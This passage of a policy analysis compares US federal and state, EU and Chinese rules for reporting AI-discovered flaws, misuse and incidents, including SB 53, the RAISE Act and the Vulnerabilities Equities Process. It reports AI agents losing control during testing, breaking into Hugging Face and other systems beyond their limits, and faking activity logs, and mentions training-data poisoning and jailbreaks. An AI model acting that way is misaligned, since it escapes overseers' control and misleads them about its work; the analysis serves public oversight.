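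DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) explains the two categories of information that the 2015 act protects. One is the cyber threat indicator, which is information necessary to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability, a way of exploiting one, malicious scouting of a network, or the harm an incident has caused. The guidance's examples include a researcher's technique for getting into an industrial control system without permission, so the pump flaw easily qualifies. An encryption weakness probably does too, because the law defines vulnerabilities broadly.

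A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a firewall rule or a program that spots malicious traffic. The term excludes anything that damages someone else's system or gets into it without permission. A developer that sent an agent to repair the town's pumps without permission would therefore get no protection, even if the repair worked.

The company must share the information for a cybersecurity purpose and first remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. In a misuse report, it would usually keep the email address an attacker used and remove the names of the people who received the emails. The guidance also warns that the act may not cover bulk network logs, although a company can extract the indicators from them. The same is probably true of raw transcripts of an agent's test runs.

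A company that meets these conditions gets several protections:

- **Liability.** Nobody can sue it for sharing the information, provided it uses an approved route.
- **Antitrust.** Rival companies can exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help each other respond to a threat, without breaking federal antitrust law. They still can't use the exchange as cover for fixing prices.
- **Public records.** Federal, state and local public-records laws don't apply to the information.
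- **Regulation.** Agencies can't use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, though it can inform new rules on cyber security.
- **Secrets.** Sharing doesn't give up trade-secret protection or legal privilege.

A company gets the liability protection when it sends an indicator to another private company, or to Homeland Security through an automated system, a web form or an email to CISA. If it sends the indicator to the NSA instead, it gets the other protections but generally not that one. According to DHS and DOJ, this is true even if the NSA immediately passes the information to Homeland Security.

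Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly took their encryption findings to the NSA and CAISI. If they didn't also use Homeland Security's channel, the act wouldn't have protected them from a lawsuit over the disclosure. The risk was probably small, since it is hard to imagine who would have sued. A developer that reports a flaw in another company's product faces more risk, because that company may claim that the report was wrong or broke a confidence. Developers that report flaws to the Treasury's clearinghouse could also lack protection. The act makes an exception for a company talking to its own federal regulator about a threat, but frontier developers generally don't have one.

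The liability protection is also seriously limited for developer incidents because it covers only the act of sharing. The utility could still sue the developer for switching off its pumps. The government can also use shared indicators to investigate certain crimes, including violations of the main anti-hacking law. A company's lawyers might well therefore advise it to say as little as possible about what its agent did.

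### Is a capability result a threat indicator?

The 2015 sharing act covers attributes of a threat or a vulnerability, so it usually doesn't cover a model's high score on a hacking test, which describes neither. The act defines a threat as an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm it. If a model could attack a utility but nobody has used it to do so, no such action has taken place.

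A developer could still share parts of the result. If a model got through a series of defences by combining four flaws, the flaws and the method of combining them would count as indicators. The guidance also allows background information that a reader needs to understand an indicator. CISA would very much want to know that the model took 20 minutes and succeeded nine times out of ten, but neither fact is necessary to describe the flaws, so the developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it to leave both out.

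Some other AI findings are hard to classify. It isn't clear that the safeguards a jailbreak gets around count as a "security control", a term for measures that protect computer systems. In a distillation attack, someone trains a model on large numbers of another model's answers to copy its abilities. The act excludes actions that only break a consumer service's terms, and a company doing the copying might argue that it did nothing more.

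Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add terms such as distillation attacks. He is probably right on both points, but a good argument may not be enough for a company deciding whether to send the government an embarrassing finding by the end of the day.

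The table assumes that CIRCIA's final rule resembles the proposal and that the 2015 act is in force.

| Finding | Who must report under CIRCIA | What the 2015 sharing act protects |
|---|---|---|
| Capability result | Nobody | Only details of specific flaws, methods or threats |
| Third-party flaw | Nobody, until someone uses it in a substantial incident; then the victim | The report of the flaw |
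| Developer incident | The victim; the developer only if its own systems also suffered a substantial incident | Technical details, but not the developer's liability for the break-in |
| Misuse report | The victim | Technical details, without unrelated personal information |

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress wrote the 2015 act to expire after ten years and hasn't agreed on a long-term renewal. The protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to CISA guidance cited in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The September stopgap that extended the Defense Production Act also extended this act to December 11. Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that House leaders released another stopgap on December 8, which would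 extend the act to March 19.

Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has been the main obstacle to a long-term renewal. He won't support one unless it stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored bills to extend the act to 2035, and the House added a similar extension to its version of the annual defence bill. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who co-sponsored one of Peters's bills, to take over the committee in January, which should make a long renewal easier.

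When the act lapses, companies can still share information, but the act protects only what they shared before the lapse. In MeriTalk's *Shutdown Leaves Cyber Info Sharing in Legal Limbo, Experts Warn*, a former CISA official said that staff with something new to report would have to consult their lawyers first. The first lapse began shortly after Anthropic discovered the Chinese espionage campaign. Any indicators Anthropic passed to other developers in October 2025 would have lacked the act's antitrust protection.

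The damage is easy to exaggerate. The Congressional Research Service warned that some forms of private sharing "may collapse" without the act, but Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change. He thought the uncertainty had mainly discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That could matter more for AI developers than for banks, which have shared threat data for decades. Other laws provide some of the same protections. For example, a separate programme can keep voluntary incident reports to CISA from public disclosure, according to Mascellino.

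Legal protection doesn't guarantee that companies will share. Homeland Security's automated system mostly distributes indicators from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department's inspector general found that the number of indicators passing through the system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, when the act was fully in force.

The White House evidently wants more information sharing. On December 7 it told regulatory agencies to review their policies immediately and find ways to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

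### Private exchanges between developers

Developers also share findings with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, which runs a private exchange for its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. The exchange also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

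This is broader than what the 2015 act covers. The act's antitrust exemption would cover two members sharing information about the pump flaw. It probably wouldn't cover them comparing how well their unreleased models perform on hacking tests, and it clearly doesn't cover a biological finding with no connection to computer security. These gaps help explain why Meserole, the Forum's director, asked Congress for clearer guidance, and why 35 House members wanted to know whether the act needed amending.

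Through an exchange like this, members can quickly warn each other about an attacker who has moved from one company's model to another's. But the government isn't a member, and neither is xAI, which signed the White House Accord. Meserole described each developer's channel to CAISI as a separate, voluntary arrangement. A finding could therefore reach five rival companies without reaching CISA.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed connecting the two sides through an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the National Cyber Director, to spread warnings about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Banks, power companies and other industries already have centres like this. A bank that spots a new attack tells its centre, which warns the other members, often without naming the bank.

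Banerjee and Aarne (2026) were still recommending in *AI Integrity* that Homeland Security establish the centre, which suggests that it wasn't operating when they wrote. They wanted frontier developers and national security agencies to exchange intelligence through it. They were mainly concerned about attackers secretly tampering with models, for instance by planting malicious text in the training data. A developer that discovered such an attack would need to know whether intelligence agencies had seen the same attackers elsewhere, and the agencies would need to know which models the attack had affected.

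Meserole would rather build on existing channels than create new institutions, because people who already trust each other can move faster. He also wants those channels to focus on the most important findings rather than on volume. The argument is sensible, though he heads one of those channels. It is less persuasive because the Forum's exchange includes neither the government nor all the leading developers. A new centre could include everyone but would take time to earn their trust.

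### Whether CISA could handle the reports

CISA would have to do most of the work under both laws. It expected its 2024 proposal to produce about 210,000 reports by 2033, and it would have to work out which of them describe the same attack and who else needs a warning. That would be a heavy workload for an agency that has lost nearly a third of its staff.

Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had been issuing fewer alerts, and that NIST now adds explanatory detail to only some of the flaws listed in its public database. He blamed both on a shortage of staff and money. If CISA receives a report about the pump software and takes three weeks to read it, the utilities are no safer during those weeks than if the developer had not reported it.

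Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reported in September that the agency was close to a large round of hiring. But new staff will need time to learn the job, and the White House has asked Congress for deeper cuts to the agency. CISA also needs people who understand AI agents well enough to recognise one in a utility's incident report, and frontier developers can pay those people far more than the government can.

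## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: incident reports that go to states

California has required frontier developers to report certain incidents since January 1, 2026, when Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the bill in September 2025. CIRCIA's reporting rule was still under White House review in November 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the think tank AEI.

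Both laws are narrower than their sponsors first wanted. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. Eight of the state's members of Congress had written to him calling the dangers behind the bill "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its text with California's. The compromise used much of California's wording but kept several of New York's provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026.

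### Who reports, where and how fast

The California terms below come from *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). For New York, the law firm Davis Polk describes who reports and to whom, Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the deadline, and Hochul's announcement gives the penalties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | All frontier developers |
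| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after identifying the incident |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Public records | Incident reports are exempt | General exemptions cover trade secrets and computer security |
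| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

California's SB 53 requires developers of any size to report incidents, but its penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. Each state's attorney general brings the enforcement cases. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities, according to AI Law Wiki.

Since 2017, New York's financial regulator has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, so it has relevant experience for handling reports about AI agents. It will probably have more trouble understanding the subject matter than administering the deadline.

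### What California counts as an incident

Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is any of these:

- someone gets into, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this "results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- the developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to bring out that behaviour

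A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading its developer's or user's control; or acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft.

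These conditions exclude most of what a cyber agency would want to know. If a developer's test agent switched off a town's water pumps, the developer would have to report it if residents fell ill, but almost certainly not if an operator restarted the pumps before anyone was hurt. If a foreign spy agency stole the weights of Anthropic's Mythos, California would have no right to a report until someone was injured.

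The part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers uses a broader definition, which also counts a theft of weights if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property". The reporting part omits those words, though the bill's drafters evidently knew how to include them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

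Most developer incidents therefore fall outside the law. At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Snow was right about the three parts of the definition that depend on harm, but the deception clause is less clear. Later that month, METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive the company, so the exception for tests might not apply. A prosecutor would still have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which would be hard when the agents were looking for the answers to an exercise. The office has shown no sign of changing its position. It told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to force AI companies to report every cyber incident to the state.

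### A weakness in public encryption

Under California's SB 53, discovering a weakness in public encryption is not a critical safety incident if it has caused no harm and the model has stayed under control. Unless the model deceived its developer, the law requires a report only after harm has happened, even if the discovery creates an enormous risk. This is because the definition uses the phrases "harm resulting from" and "causing death or bodily injury".

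The definition of catastrophic risk creates a second obstacle. Suppose criminals learned of the weakness and used it to steal $2 billion from banks. The damage would be large enough to qualify, but SB 53 counts a cyberattack only when a model carries it out without meaningful supervision, and here people would have planned and directed the theft. The developer would therefore probably not have to report the weakness.

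The answer is very likely the same in New York. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, say that the final law aligns some key definitions with California's, though other provisions differ markedly. The law also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules, which could clarify doubtful cases, but the office would struggle to apply a law about incidents to a mathematical discovery. Neither state could have counted on Anthropic or OpenAI to report the weaknesses they took to the NSA.

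Third-party flaws fail for the same reason. Anthropic could find thousands of zero-days with Mythos without having a single incident to report.

The state laws cover misuse slightly better, but only in extreme cases. In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, human operators chose the targets and checked Claude's work, and nobody is known to have been injured. Even a death might not have to be reported. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers and one patient died, the developer could argue that nobody had lost control of the model, because it did what its user wanted. One death is also far below the catastrophic threshold.

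### Summaries of risks from internal use

SB 53 is more useful for capability results because some of its duties don't depend on an incident. Before a large developer makes a new model available to outsiders, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. This duty also covers limited releases, unless outsiders get the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. It would have applied when Anthropic gave Mythos to the first members of Project Glasswing, because they wanted to find flaws in their own systems. A company can remove details to protect trade secrets, cyber security or national security. It must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator with a subpoena would at least know that the missing passages still existed.

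Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives the state in writing.

This part of the law would most plausibly have applied to the research model OpenAI never meant to release. If a developer concluded in May that its internal agents could break into outside systems unsupervised and cause damage on that scale, it should tell California in its next summary, even if no agent had yet done so. The summary might also mention a model's ability to attack encryption, if the developer had considered whether the model could use that ability unsupervised.

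But the state gets only a summary, and the company chooses how to assess the risk. The summary must cover the company's assessments, not individual events. If an agent took over part of a test system, the company could leave that out of the next summary unless it had assessed what the takeover meant for catastrophic risk.

### How a report could reach a federal agency

California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services "may transmit" incident reports to the federal government, but they don't have to. The law sets no deadline and names no federal agency to receive the reports. Before sending one, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cyber security or national security. The law thus lists national security as a reason for caution, though an official could reasonably treat it as a reason to call the NSA immediately.

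Suppose a developer discovers on June 1 that its agent shut down the town's pumps and made people ill. It has until June 16 to tell the Office of Emergency Services, which could pass the report to CISA at any time, or not at all. The office runs the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, which already works with the FBI and Homeland Security, so the practical obstacles to sharing the report are small. If people were still in imminent danger, the developer would have to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If that authority were the FBI, the federal government would learn of the incident before the state.

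The law expressly permits California to share incident reports and reports from employees. It neither expressly permits nor forbids sharing the summaries of internal risk, but it requires the office to restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know", which a cautious lawyer might read as excluding federal agencies. This is unfortunate, because those summaries are the most likely way for the federal government to learn of risks from an unreleased model.

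Employees can report directly to the federal government instead of the state. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they go to "a federal authority" with evidence that their company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who had watched agents escape from a test might qualify, but a mathematician worried about an encryption weakness would be less likely to, because of how the law defines catastrophic risk.

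California exempts these reports from its public-records law, but once a report reached CISA or the FBI, the federal Freedom of Information Act would govern public access to it. That act has its own exemptions for trade secrets and law enforcement. New York's reports go to the Department of Financial Services, so federal agencies would depend on state officials to pass them on there too.

There is no public evidence that California had sent any incident report to a federal agency by early December 2026, though it may have had none to send. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether companies have had nothing to report or have failed to report. From January 1, 2027, the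 Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports of anonymised totals, which should make this slightly easier to judge.

### Accepting a federal standard instead

SB 53 also allows developers to follow a federal reporting standard instead of California's. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and which aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. The federal standard doesn't have to require any reports to California. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard counts as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones.

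If the company breaks the federal standard after making that declaration, it also breaks California law. Because the provision covers guidance documents, this could make a voluntary federal scheme partly enforceable. The White House task force has asked Emil Michael to build an early-warning system for breaches and jailbreaks. If the federal government published standards for that system and California judged them equivalent, California's attorney general could seek penalties from a large developer that opted in and then failed to report.

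CIRCIA would be a less natural candidate for designation. Its 72-hour deadline is stricter, but the law covers incidents at infrastructure organisations and could miss a model that deceives its developer without compromising a system. According to Davis Polk, New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives for incident reporting. Neither state appears to have announced a designation.

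### What California has learned through enforcement

California has learned more from a subpoena than from any known SB 53 report. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena at the start of October. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A state prosecutor got that number with a subpoena. Representative Casar had asked OpenAI in August, in a letter from 29 members of Congress, how often its models had exceeded their limits, but hadn't received a total. The prosecutor and Casar may have been counting slightly different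 things.

Bonta still considers the answers inadequate. The complaint alleges that OpenAI supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, but withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". A court hasn't ruled on these allegations. Johnson had asked OpenAI for comment for *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

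The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. That makes sense because a claim about safeguards and misleading assurances doesn't require proof that the breach met SB 53's definition. That month, four non-profit groups also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as a false tip to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. Both would interest a regulator, but neither involved an obvious physical injury.

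In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, saying it had broken its own safety commitments by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that violates its published safety framework. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). As of early December, no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known.

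After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom's office says SB 53 was designed to be updated. The law requires annual recommendations on who should count as a frontier developer and which models to cover, but not on what counts as an incident, so the Legislature would have to take that up on its own initiative. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, says California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

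### Should federal law replace the state reports?

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The strongest practical argument for it is that a company dealing with an emergency shouldn't have to work out what to tell several governments. If an agent injured someone, its developer could have to report to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, and perhaps file a CIRCIA report as well. The engineers who understand the incident would have to help write the reports while trying to contain the agent. So far this burden is mostly theoretical, because the states' definitions cover so few incidents.

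Secrecy is a more serious concern, because a state emergency office is a poor place to keep classified details of a weakness found by AI. But California's incident form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A company could usually provide that without revealing exploit code. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the Pentagon could already protect some secrets through its contracts.

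The main argument against preemption is that no general federal reporting duty exists to replace the state laws. If Congress blocked those laws before creating its own duty, developers would be legally required to report even fewer incidents. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told Mission Local that the federal level was the better place to regulate AI, and he may be right. Congress could also copy SB 53 and forbid states to go further, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in 2026 support that objection, though they also suggest that an attorney general who suspects a violation can find out quite a lot.

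A federal reporting duty at least as broad as California's would be better for CISA and the NSA, because developers could report to them directly. SB 53 provides for equivalent federal standards, so the federal duty would remove much of the duplication in California without overriding the state's law.

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI but has not yet stopped these two laws. In a December 2025 executive order, the president told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration needs Congress, a court, or an agency with the legal authority to do so. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled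 against SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

A lawsuit xAI filed in December 2025 gives some idea of how a constitutional challenge might go. It targets a different California law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". This argument would be weaker against SB 53's incident reports, which go confidentially to the state, than against its requirement to publish risk assessments.

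MultiState (2025) suggested that matching laws in California and New York could better withstand a preemption challenge. Similar wording weakens the complaint that state rules conflict, but it wouldn't protect either law if Congress clearly chose to override them.

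## What governments do with the flaws they receive: the United States, the European Union and China

If frontier developers had to report their findings directly to federal agencies, some unpatched flaws would reach people whose job is to break into foreign computers. An agency that learns of a flaw can get it fixed, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. As long as the agency keeps the flaw secret, everyone who uses the software stays exposed, including Americans.

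For years the NSA broke into Windows computers with an exploit called EternalBlue, and it reportedly told Microsoft about the underlying flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the exploit. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April, and in May North Korean hackers used it to spread WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted British hospitals. Many victims hadn't installed the patch, so an earlier warning to Microsoft would have helped mainly by giving them more time to install it.

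### How the United States decides whether to keep a flaw

Federal agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means competing interests. The process dates from 2010, but the first Trump administration published its charter only in November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) described the release as a response to demands for openness, which had grown after the Shadow Brokers leaks.

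An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public and to the product's maker is supposed to submit it, with a recommendation, to a secretariat at the NSA. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to respond. If the agencies disagree, they try to settle it themselves before it goes to the Equities Review Board. The board has members from the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department.

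The charter favours disclosure unless the government has an overriding interest in using the flaw. If the flaw were the overlong password in the town's pump software, the board would consider how many utilities use the software, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do, and whether utilities would install a patch. It would weigh these against the flaw's value for spying or law enforcement, taking into account whether agencies could get the same information another way. It would also consider relations with companies and allies.

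The board has options besides telling the maker about a flaw or keeping it secret. Agencies can tell utilities how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, warn allies privately, or limit their own use of the flaw. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The exceptions are broad. Agreements with foreign governments or private companies can limit what the government may disclose, and a classified annex deals with sensitive operations. The process also leaves out poor configuration, so it wouldn't have covered the exposed login details that OpenAI's agents used at Hugging Face.

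The Director of National Intelligence must tell Congress's intelligence committees each year how many flaws agencies submitted, excluded and disclosed, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The director must also publish how many flaws agencies disclosed and how many of those the makers then patched. The public figures should go back to 2018, but only those for fiscal 2023 had appeared when Zero Day reported.

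Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Ten were reconsiderations from earlier years, so the government had presumably kept them for a while. The intelligence agencies don't collect data on how many flaws the makers patched, which is a strange omission for a process meant to weigh the benefits of patching. The published number also excludes the flaws agencies kept, so it doesn't show whether they keep many or few. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but that doesn't help much either because it gave no total.

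No statute requires the government to follow the charter. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), Andi Wilson of the think tank New America warned that any administration could change the process "with the stroke of a pen". Senators had introduced a bill in May 2017 to put the process into law. Congress didn't pass it, but the charter adopted many of its provisions.

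### Would an AI developer's report enter the process?

What the US government does with a flaw depends mostly on whom the developer tells first. Under the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a flaw counts as publicly known once the software's maker is aware of it. If the developer has already told the maker, the Equities Review Board doesn't have to decide whether to disclose the flaw. The NSA could still use it against targets that hadn't installed the patch.

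The leading AI developers normally report the flaws they find to the software's maker. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, the company validates a finding, has a security engineer review it, sends it to the maker, and usually publishes it only with the maker's consent. Anthropic sends many of its findings to six outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw and write a report for the software's maintainers. However, Anthropic says it hasn't yet reported many confirmed flaws to maintainers because it lacks the capacity. If a government agency learned of one of these flaws before the maintainers did, it would have a zero-day.

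Flaws that the NSA finds by running Mythos itself are the government's own discoveries and should go through the process. According to eWeek, the agency was impressed by how quickly the model found flaws in Microsoft's software. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says Anthropic's engineers have been helping NSA officials build custom applications with the model, though it isn't clear whether the agency uses it in live operations.

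The June executive order could widen the charter's exception for private agreements. The order, published in the Federal Register, lets developers give the government access to covered models subject to nondisclosure requirements. If those requirements are broad enough, an agency could argue that the exception covers a flaw it found while testing a model. The order doesn't mention the equities process, and it doesn't forbid agencies in the clearinghouse from keeping a flaw secret.

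AI also weakens the best argument for keeping flaws secret, that nobody else is likely to find them. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits. The exploits and their flaws had survived for 6.9 years on average, and Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. These figures come from a time when finding flaws required scarce human experts. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, suggests that faster discovery will leave agencies with fewer usable flaws. An agency might respond by becoming more reluctant to disclose the flaws it has left, even though adversaries are now more likely to find each one.

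The number of flaws is another problem. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, who ran the process as President Obama's cyber security coordinator, argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that it must change to handle the many flaws AI will discover. Letting ten departments and agencies comment on each flaw may work for a few dozen a year, but it would not work for thousands.

### Europe's duty on makers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities in the hardware and software they sell in the EU. A vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without permission. The duty took effect on September 11, 2026, and covers products already on the market.

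The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation. Within 72 hours it must describe the product, the general nature of the flaw and exploit, and what users can do. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. Similar deadlines apply to severe incidents that threaten a product's security, such as an intruder reaching the system that distributes its updates. For these, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour report.

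The maker submits its reports through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. They go to ENISA and to a national response team, usually in the country where the maker has its main EU base. That team passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, though it can delay this for security reasons. From December 2027, fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

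If a developer's model finds the flaw in the pump software before any attacker does, the developer has no duty to report it under the act because it didn't make the software. Even if the developer tells the maker, the maker doesn't have to report the flaw to the authorities, because nobody has exploited it. If criminals later use the flaw to switch off a town's pumps, the maker must send its warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack.

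Requiring makers to report flaws has clear advantages, because a maker knows which versions are vulnerable, can write the fix and can usually reach its customers. But a maker can't report a flaw it hasn't heard about. Requiring whoever discovers a flaw to report it could give the government months of extra warning, though the government would also hold many more secrets that attackers would like to steal.

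The act is also a poor fit for accidents involving AI agents. Even if the duty had been in force in July, JFrog could have argued that the attack on Artifactory involved no malicious actor, because OpenAI's agents had attacked OpenAI's own copy. The act would also not cover the withheld encryption weaknesses unless someone exploited them, and even then it would be hard to say which maker's product had the flaw.

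From December 2027, a maker that finds a flaw in a component of its product, including open-source code, will have to tell whoever makes or maintains that component. This is the closest the act comes to requiring those who find flaws to report them. Anyone can also report a flaw voluntarily to ENISA or a national team.

### The EU's code for AI developers

A different European law, the AI Act, requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused.

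| What the model was involved in | Initial report due after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

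The company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports cover the chain of events, the harm and the likely cause.

The second row fits the events of 2026 much better than California's definition does, because it doesn't require an injury. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on July 20, so an initial report would arguably have been due by July 25. OpenAI might have replied that the stronger of its two models was never on the European market. Either way, the AI Office couldn't have fined OpenAI at the time, because its enforcement powers began on August 2.

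Neither the act nor the code requires developers to report flaws they find in other companies' software. Developers have to report misuse only if it leads to one of the listed harms. Signatories send capability results to the AI Office separately, in a safety report they submit when they put a model on the market.

### China's 48-hour rule

China's rules on network product vulnerabilities took effect on September 1, 2021. A maker that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, whether or not anyone has exploited it and whether or not a fix exists. The report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical features, its danger and how widely it could cause harm.

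The rules encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry but don't require it. Researchers generally can't publish a flaw before the product's maker has a fix, and they can't give unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the maker. So if Moonshot's model found a flaw in Windows, the company could tell Microsoft but not CISA.

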